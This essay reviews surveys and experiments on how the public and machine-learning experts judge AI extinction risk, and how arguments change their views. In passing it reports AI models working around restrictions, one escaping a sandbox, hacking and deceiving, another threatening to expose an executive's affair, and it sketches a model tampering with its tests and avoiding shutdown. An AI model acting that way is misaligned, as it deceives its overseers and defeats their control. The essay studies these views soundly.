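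Political views also predict concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity has since risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Mental models would explain this split only if liberals had changed their picture of AI since 2023 and conservatives had not. It seems more likely that the two groups listened to different people or trusted AI companies to different degrees.

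Working in the technology industry doesn't seem to make people much less worried about technology. In a YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. The question wasn't specifically about AI, however, and people can work in the industry without knowing how a language model works.

### The reasons people gave in 2023

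In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement signed by many prominent AI researchers. It said that the world should give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In an initial survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organization Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new participants through Prolific, showed them the statement and asked them to explain their response. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An explanation could count toward several themes.

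| Reason for disagreeing | Share | An answer of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People control AI | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
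| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | AI could not do it "without a physical body" |

Only the explanations about control, capability and a body depend directly on how people picture the system. Together they make up at most 14% of all explanations, or about 49 people, which is under 5% of everyone who took the survey.

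This count probably misses some people, because the researchers recorded only what participants wrote, without guessing at the beliefs behind it. Some "not yet" answers also involved a picture of AI. One person wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which is close to the autocomplete view, and another complained that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. But even if every "not yet" answer depended on such a picture, the total would be at most 36%. The "not extinction" answers are harder to interpret, because many of them gave no reason why AI would not cause extinction.

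But some people in the "control" group didn't hold the program view. One thought AI need not lead to extinction as long as somebody regulated it. That is a prediction about governments, and someone who understands language models very well could make it.

The most common reason had a lot to do with the wording of the statement, which compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. People who had just read that comparison often objected to it. One agreed that AI "isn't inherently good" but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as world crises. Others thought climate change would arrive sooner. Some of these people might support strict rules for AI companies, and Rethink Priorities warns against assuming they would oppose action on AI risk.

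Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The dividing age was only 30, so the sample was much younger than the American public. If about a fifth of American adults are under 30, the share of all adults who disagreed and gave this reason would be about 31%, rather than the sample's 36%. The same adjustment raises the share for "AI will not cause extinction" from 23% to about 27%. Rethink Priorities had not planned these age comparisons and recommends confirming them in a larger study.

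The explanations may also be rationalizations. A man who finds the subject silly may, when asked for a reason on a form, write that people will always be able to program AI. If so, correcting his belief about programming would not change his opinion of AI risk.

### "It will only do as programed"

Several answers about control closely match the program view. One person called AI "a programmable machine, not capable of taking over the world". Another thought it should be easy to program AI to act responsibly. A third reasoned that companies can clearly control exactly what an AI does, because most have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content.

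Companies do write filters that block certain types of text, but these filters are poor evidence that a company can control everything a model does once the model can send emails and run programs.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each reported that, during tests or internal use, Claude models had taken actions nobody intended, in some cases by working around a restriction. The incidents contradict the belief that an AI does only what people program it to do, but they reportedly did little harm and are not evidence that AI will cause extinction.

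The answers about capability contain a different mistake. One participant thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". This person didn't see AI as a person, but assumed that only something like a person could be dangerous. An AI agent that pursues a badly chosen goal could do damage whether or not it feels anything, so people who reject the person view may dismiss a risk that doesn't depend on it.

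One participant said they did not fully understand AI and asked why people could not simply shut off the computer running a dangerous AI system. This is a reasonable question, and experts disagree about the answer.

### After 2023

The 2023 answers partly reflect what AI could do at the time. One participant who wrote that AI couldn't make large decisions on its own was describing systems that mostly answered questions. Another thought AI might become a serious concern "in a few years". Such people could have changed their minds since then because AI has changed, even if they still reason the same way.

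Participants who answered "not yet" also assume there will be time to act later. A person who expects steady progress may see no hurry, but a capability that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. Trippenbach and colleagues' point about underestimating compound growth could apply to these participants. But it doesn't show that AI will grow this way, and some of them may have considered rapid growth and rejected it.

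Nobody seems to have sorted the public's reasons this way using newer answers. The nearest equivalent is a survey of about 5,600 US adults that Rethink Priorities ran between February and April 2025. It measured how worried people were and their agreement with prepared statements, so it can show which opinions go together but not why people hold them.

In that survey, 19% of adults did not worry at all about AI's effects on their lives and on society, and 37% worried only a little. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 73% in Quinnipiac's later poll, since people may rarely think about AI and still say they are concerned when a pollster mentions human survival.

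About half of the participants also rated several statements from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). The average rating was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for one in favor of speeding up AI development. It was 1.0 for a statement that people should focus on present ethical problems with AI and not on more speculative harms.

People who agreed with the statement about present problems also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, even though the statement was meant to play down that danger. When the researchers removed the comparison with speculative harms and left only present problems such as bias and privacy, average agreement rose to 1.4. Many people apparently see no conflict between worrying about present problems and worrying about speculative ones, so it is less likely that everyone who wrote "other problems matter more" in 2023 was dismissing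 AI risk altogether.

### Experts who see a tool or an agent

Some experts also dismiss the risk, so ignorance of the technology does not fully explain dismissal. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two sets of beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought others exaggerate the danger. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

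Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Experts who agreed | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
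| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation and control drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

(The first statement used the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.)

Safety researchers and academics hardly differed on whether advanced AIs will develop drives of their own, averaging 3.71 and 3.35. They differed far more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 and 2.93. Their disagreement may therefore be more about whether people would keep control of a system with its own drives than about whether such a system will exist.

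The group averages may be unreliable. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. About 10% of people replied to Field's emails, and experts with an interest in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

The experts also may not form two camps. Field measured which beliefs tend to occur together, but an individual expert can hold some beliefs from each side. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the experts must therefore have thought that the risks are overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

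Field suggests that experts who are skeptical of AI risk may be unfamiliar with AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, among other things, because it could not achieve its goal if someone switched it off. The survey also covered "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

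The link was weaker in other comparisons. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Reading about AI safety may make experts worry, but worried experts also have more reason to read about it, and some choose to work on it.

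Unexpectedly, the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning than the others. Nearly all the participants knew the basics, so the skeptics did not think a chatbot follows a script. A member of the public and a machine-learning researcher may both call AI a tool, but the researcher may have considered the view that AI is an agent and found it unlikely.

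### Whether seeing a mind makes AI more frightening

In a mid-2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 US adults whether AI might harm them personally, other people in the United States, and future generations. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023) reports that people who attributed more mental capacities to language models felt less threatened, the opposite of what we would expect if people feared AI because they saw it as a person. They also trusted AI more and were less inclined to support bans on developing certain technologies, such as sentient AI.

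The measure of mental capacities probably produced part of this result. It averaged 14 ratings, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who thinks a language model has safe goals has little reason to feel threatened by it. But the average also included ratings for seeking power and for the model deciding its own goals, which people could well find frightening.

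Pauketat and colleagues found that the ratings fell into three groups. Reasoning was grouped with friendliness and human values, feelings formed a second group, and seeking power was grouped with having motives and choosing goals. The third group, which they call self-direction, is closest to what Field's more worried experts have in mind. An average over all 14 capacities can't show whether people who see self-direction in AI fear it more. The researchers recommend studying that link separately.

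The survey measured eight attitudes to AI, including perceived threat. Their most consistent predictors were age, gender, politics, religion and exposure to AI or stories about it. Respondents who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk, but they also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. Some people attribute fear of AI to films, but if films do affect opinions, they seem to make AI attractive as well as frightening.

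*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of cause because it reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the version without human terms said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI.

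The wording had little or no effect on the 718 people in these groups. A Bayesian analysis favored no effect or a small one over a substantial one. Years of reading such language might still have more influence than a single session.

Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their opinions did shift (a later section covers attempts at persuasion). They also used more human terms when they then described a conversation with a chatbot. Frightening accounts of AI may therefore lead people to describe it in human terms, though the usual assumption is that such descriptions cause the fear.

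Another experiment shows why "risk" needs a definition. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people consulted a simulated financial adviser and then rated how risky it would be to follow its investment recommendation. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a code, and either a friendly or a machine-like manner.

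Reani and colleagues found that people who saw the adviser as more human-like also tended to think it more competent, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in its recommendation. Overall, though, people who found it more human-like saw slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.10). According to the abstract, emotional trust also reduced perceived risk, but in the results it was associated with slightly more risk or made no clear difference. Everything the researchers measured explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

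The randomly assigned designs changed how human-like the adviser seemed but did not significantly change trust, so the links between trust and perceived risk are only correlations. The perceived risk was also specifically that of losing money on an investment. A person's willingness to follow a chatbot's financial advice may not match their view of whether AI could end humanity.

### Skeptics who understand the technology

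Some of the experts in Field's survey had technical reasons to doubt the danger. One thought that neural networks, including language models, could never produce AGI. Another distinguished intelligence from autonomy and argued that language models have broad understanding but no motives of their own. Neither argument depends on the belief that a language model looks up stored answers or follows a script.

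Language models have since helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to argue that they can never do original research. This does less to weaken the argument about motives, because a model can prove a theorem on request without having goals of its own. A skeptic who makes that argument still has to consider what happens when people give such a model a goal and let it act for hours without supervision.

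Other experts thought people were worrying about the wrong danger. One considered unethical corporations a more pressing problem than an "evil AI". Another described harm that accumulates slowly as fake news erodes people's shared view of the world, automation increases inequality and autonomous weapons make military confrontation more common. About half the public agrees that the people who use AI are the greater worry.

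Critics have made similar arguments in the press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned how much attention the danger of extinction deserves, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, who wanted people to focus on current problems. Meta was developing AI and had a stake in the debate, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The paper also notes that hardly any scholars have set out the skeptical position rigorously. The public therefore mostly hears it in interviews and short articles, where it may sound weaker than it is.

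Skeptics can also accept that AI might cause extinction but rank it below another danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, includes one who considered a biological catastrophe worse because it would destroy all life on Earth. The speaker thought too little time would remain for anything more meaningful to evolve. This is an "other priorities" argument, like those of the young people who wrote about climate change, and learning more about language models would not refute it.

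Some arguments in the same analysis are about the people who fear AI. Two speakers attributed that fear to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to men's anxiety that smarter machines would lower their status. These explanations could be true of some people, but a person can fear a real danger for a bad reason. Field's explanation of the skeptics has the same limit. Experts who have never heard of instrumental convergence may dismiss the danger partly for that reason, but we would still have to examine the idea to know whether they are wrong.

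## What happens when people hear arguments about AI risk

Instrumental convergence is one piece of a longer argument that people could lose control of an AI system. A common version has four premises:

1. Companies train AI systems and do not write out their behavior as rules.
2. Training can give a system aims that nobody intended.
3. A capable system can act on those aims, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money.
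4. People may then find it hard to correct the system or switch it off.

The conclusion is that people could lose control of a powerful AI system, perhaps permanently. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, includes a stronger version of the argument in which AI systems end up controlling most of the future.

Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the code it writes passes certain tests. The company wants good code, but a model that learns to tamper with the tests gets the same reward. If the model can also edit files on the company's computers, it can carry out the tampering. It would also pass more tests if it avoided being switched off.

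Doubt about a single premise greatly weakens the conclusion. Suppose a listener gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of holding for some future system, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the listener lowers one of them to 10%, the total falls to about 5%. A picture of AI that conflicts with one premise could therefore make someone dismiss this argument, though not arguments about people misusing AI.

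Speakers also leave premises out. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise and about a third of the causal claims were unstated. Listeners have to fill these gaps themselves, and may draw on their own picture of AI.

### Where each view would lead a listener to stop

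Nobody has tested how people with each of the five views respond to this argument, so the following table is inference, like the predictions about the woman with the sore knee.

| View | Premise the listener would most likely reject | Likely reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | Training can produce unintended aims | A system that only predicts words has no aims |
| Search-engine | The system can act on its aims | A store of answers does nothing until somebody asks a question |
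| Program | Companies train systems and do not write rules | Programmers wrote the behavior and can rewrite it |
| Person | Possibly none | A mind may come to resent people or want power |
| Oracle | Training can produce unintended aims | Something that knows everything would know what is right |

People who hold the program view would reject the argument earliest, because they would attribute any bad aim to the programmer and expect to fix it by changing a line of code. A commentator in The Wire Science used the reasoning in the autocomplete row, seeing "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that forms a hostile intent. The argument for AI risk doesn't require hostility, so a speaker might do better to avoid the word "aims" and describe a system that keeps acting to bring about a certain result. The reasoning in the oracle row is mistaken because a system can know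 what people want without acting on it, just as a swindler may understand a victim's wishes and still act against them.

People with the person view may accept the conclusion for a poor reason, because they expect an AI to turn on its makers out of malice or resentment, as a mistreated person might. They could lose that fear just as easily after a few polite conversations with a chatbot or after hearing that it has no feelings, though neither shows whether its training went wrong. People who picture a friendly person might never be afraid, because they trust the AI to listen to reason. In the AIMS supplement, people who attributed more mental capacities to language models felt less threatened by AI.

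A listener can also reject a premise of an AI risk argument without having a mistaken picture of AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the podcast guests, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares permanent control of a superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine. According to *Why They Disagree*, the two men agree on what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

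### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

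*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the audience, one taken before the event and one after. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that estimate and their agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

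The average answer, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 out of 5. Agreement with the statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

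| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them and the others had already made up their minds. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so an hour of discussion could have changed how well informed people felt they had been.

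The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much estimates would have changed after an hour on another subject. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% of them agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the change among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect.

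Both researchers were on stage, and one of them, Soares, was presenting the argument about AI risk. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose statement of the argument, *The Problem*, calls for governments to halt development of the technology. The polling was anonymous, but people who had just listened to Soares knew which answer he hoped for.

The survey included no questions about how people think AI works. Someone can have heard a lot about the risk of extinction from AI and still believe that programmers write a chatbot's answers.

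### How much estimates move anyway

A casual poll by AI Impacts, the group behind the list of ten arguments, shows why a control matters. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the risk that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or disempowerment, before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. The average starting estimate was 24%. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

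One of the eleven arguments was a control whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The poll presented it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did even less to raise estimates of the risk. Many people's answers evidently shift a little when they are asked the same question twice.

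Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. But at Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the median respondent had started with an estimate of 11%. As a reader of the poll pointed out, people may have moved their estimates toward the experts' number.

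Arguments about human activity getting out of control, including those about dangerous tools and the speed of change, raised readers' estimates of the risk more than arguments about AI systems with bad goals. We would expect this if many people's pictures of AI conflict with the premise that AI systems can have aims and act on them, but not with the idea that humans could misuse AI. People may also find misuse more familiar. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

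The results also depend on how researchers ask about change. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, compared with the 33% who raised their estimates after an hour at Harvard. The difference probably arises because people who have just read a warning find it natural to say it affected them.

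### Extinction, jobs and children

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three warnings on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the warnings and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

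The method forces people to choose between messages that they might otherwise have rated equally highly. But it measures only relative appeal, so the last message on a list may still persuade people, and the first may persuade hardly anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt "what's even real", lowered the average score of the mental-health theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

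Job loss, the winning theme, may not produce much action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public in favor of regulation. They hope that concern about present harms will lead to measures, such as safety testing before release, that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they acknowledge that campaigns could instead end in token measures such as age limits on chatbots.

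Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a distant catastrophe takes attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to see five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, each with an opening passage, or to see none.

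The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of 10, but the result was borderline after a correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the next experiment, which had 4,800 participants. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

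This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make an individual care less about bias. It's weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, because their space and time are limited. A participant can rate every danger higher, but an editor who gives one story more space has less for the others.

The two studies are compatible, because a message can change what people believe without making them act.

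### Real incidents and science fiction

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions with dials. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

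In the second round, the firm used a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of the executives. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

The incident gave listeners evidence that a system can do things nobody intended and can act on the world, premises they would otherwise have had to take on trust. Someone who pictures a language model as a program or a search engine would find the incident hard to explain. The executives' poor results also fit the AI Impacts poll, in which expert opinion was the least effective argument.

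But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, including replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. There was no control group, and the report gives no scores. The firm was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, although participants supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

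Participants in the second round mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. They may have used the films as shorthand for losing control of a machine, or they may have pictured a machine that hates people. If they pictured a machine that hates people, the message persuaded them by encouraging them to see AI as a person.

Something similar may have happened to the 97 people who read warnings of AI catastrophe in an experiment by Hou and colleagues. The reading included an account of a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterward they described a chatbot in more human terms, thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and had less confidence in safety testing.

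Hou and colleagues found no clear change in views on losing control of AI among people who read the warnings, but they asked different questions before and after, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Average agreement fell by 0.14 points in this group, by 0.29 to 0.41 among people who read neutral articles about language models, and by about 0.7 among people who read about recommendation systems. People who read the warnings ended up more worried about losing control than the other readers, but the researchers did not test that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

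### The missing measurement

None of these studies can show whether a person's picture of AI affects how they respond to an argument about risk.

| Study | Comparison group | What it recorded about people's picture of AI | Position on policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kestin and Soares | None | Nothing | Soares' institute wants governments to halt development |
| AI Impacts | Readers of a control argument | Nothing | No policy proposed |
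| Trippenbach and colleagues | None | Nothing | Want public pressure for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who saw no headlines | Nothing before the headlines | No policy proposed |
| Engagious | None | Nothing | Tested messages in favor of regulation |
| Hou and colleagues | Readers of neutral articles | Human terms in a short description | No policy proposed |
| Field | Readers of an ordinary news article | Beliefs about goals and switching AI off | No policy proposed |

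Field's survey of experts comes closest, because its statements about AIs without goals and about turning AIs off nearly match the second and fourth premises. After rating the statements, each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

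Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Field does not report whether experts who saw AI as a tool changed their views more or less than the others. Some experts objected to the reasoning rather than to any picture of AI. One complained that a passage extrapolated "naively from a graph" and said that trends cannot predict the future.

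The link between mental models and receptiveness to arguments about AI risk is therefore untested. An experiment to test it for the program view could have four steps:

1. Ask people to explain in their own words how a chatbot produces an answer, and how its maker would change its behavior. Measure their agreement with each premise, and select those who think programmers write the answers.
2. A week later, randomly give them either a short lesson on how companies train models or an equally long lesson on another subject. Check whether the first lesson changed their explanations.
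3. Randomly give them the loss-of-control argument, an argument about people misusing AI, or a neutral text.
4. Measure their agreement with each premise and with the conclusion, ask for their reasons, and offer them a real petition to sign. Repeat the questions a month later.

If the program view is what blocks the argument, the lesson should make the loss-of-control argument more persuasive but make little difference to the one about misuse. The quantity to estimate is

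extra effect = (A₁ − N₁) − (A₀ − N₀)

where A is the average agreement with the conclusion among people who read the loss-of-control argument, N is the average among those who read the neutral text, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for people who did and did not have the lesson on training.

The study would need about 8,000 people for these four groups alone to have an 80% chance of detecting that the lesson strengthens the argument's effect. This assumes that answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, that the argument alone raises agreement by 0.25 points (about as much as the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability), and that the lesson increases this effect by half. Only 21% of Americans chose the program view in Searchlight's survey, so researchers might have to screen nearly 40,000 people to find 8,000 who hold it. Comparing each person's answers before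 and after would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half.

People's reasons would be as important as their ratings. With ratings alone, an argument would seem equally successful whether it led someone to expect a resentful machine or to understand that training can go wrong.
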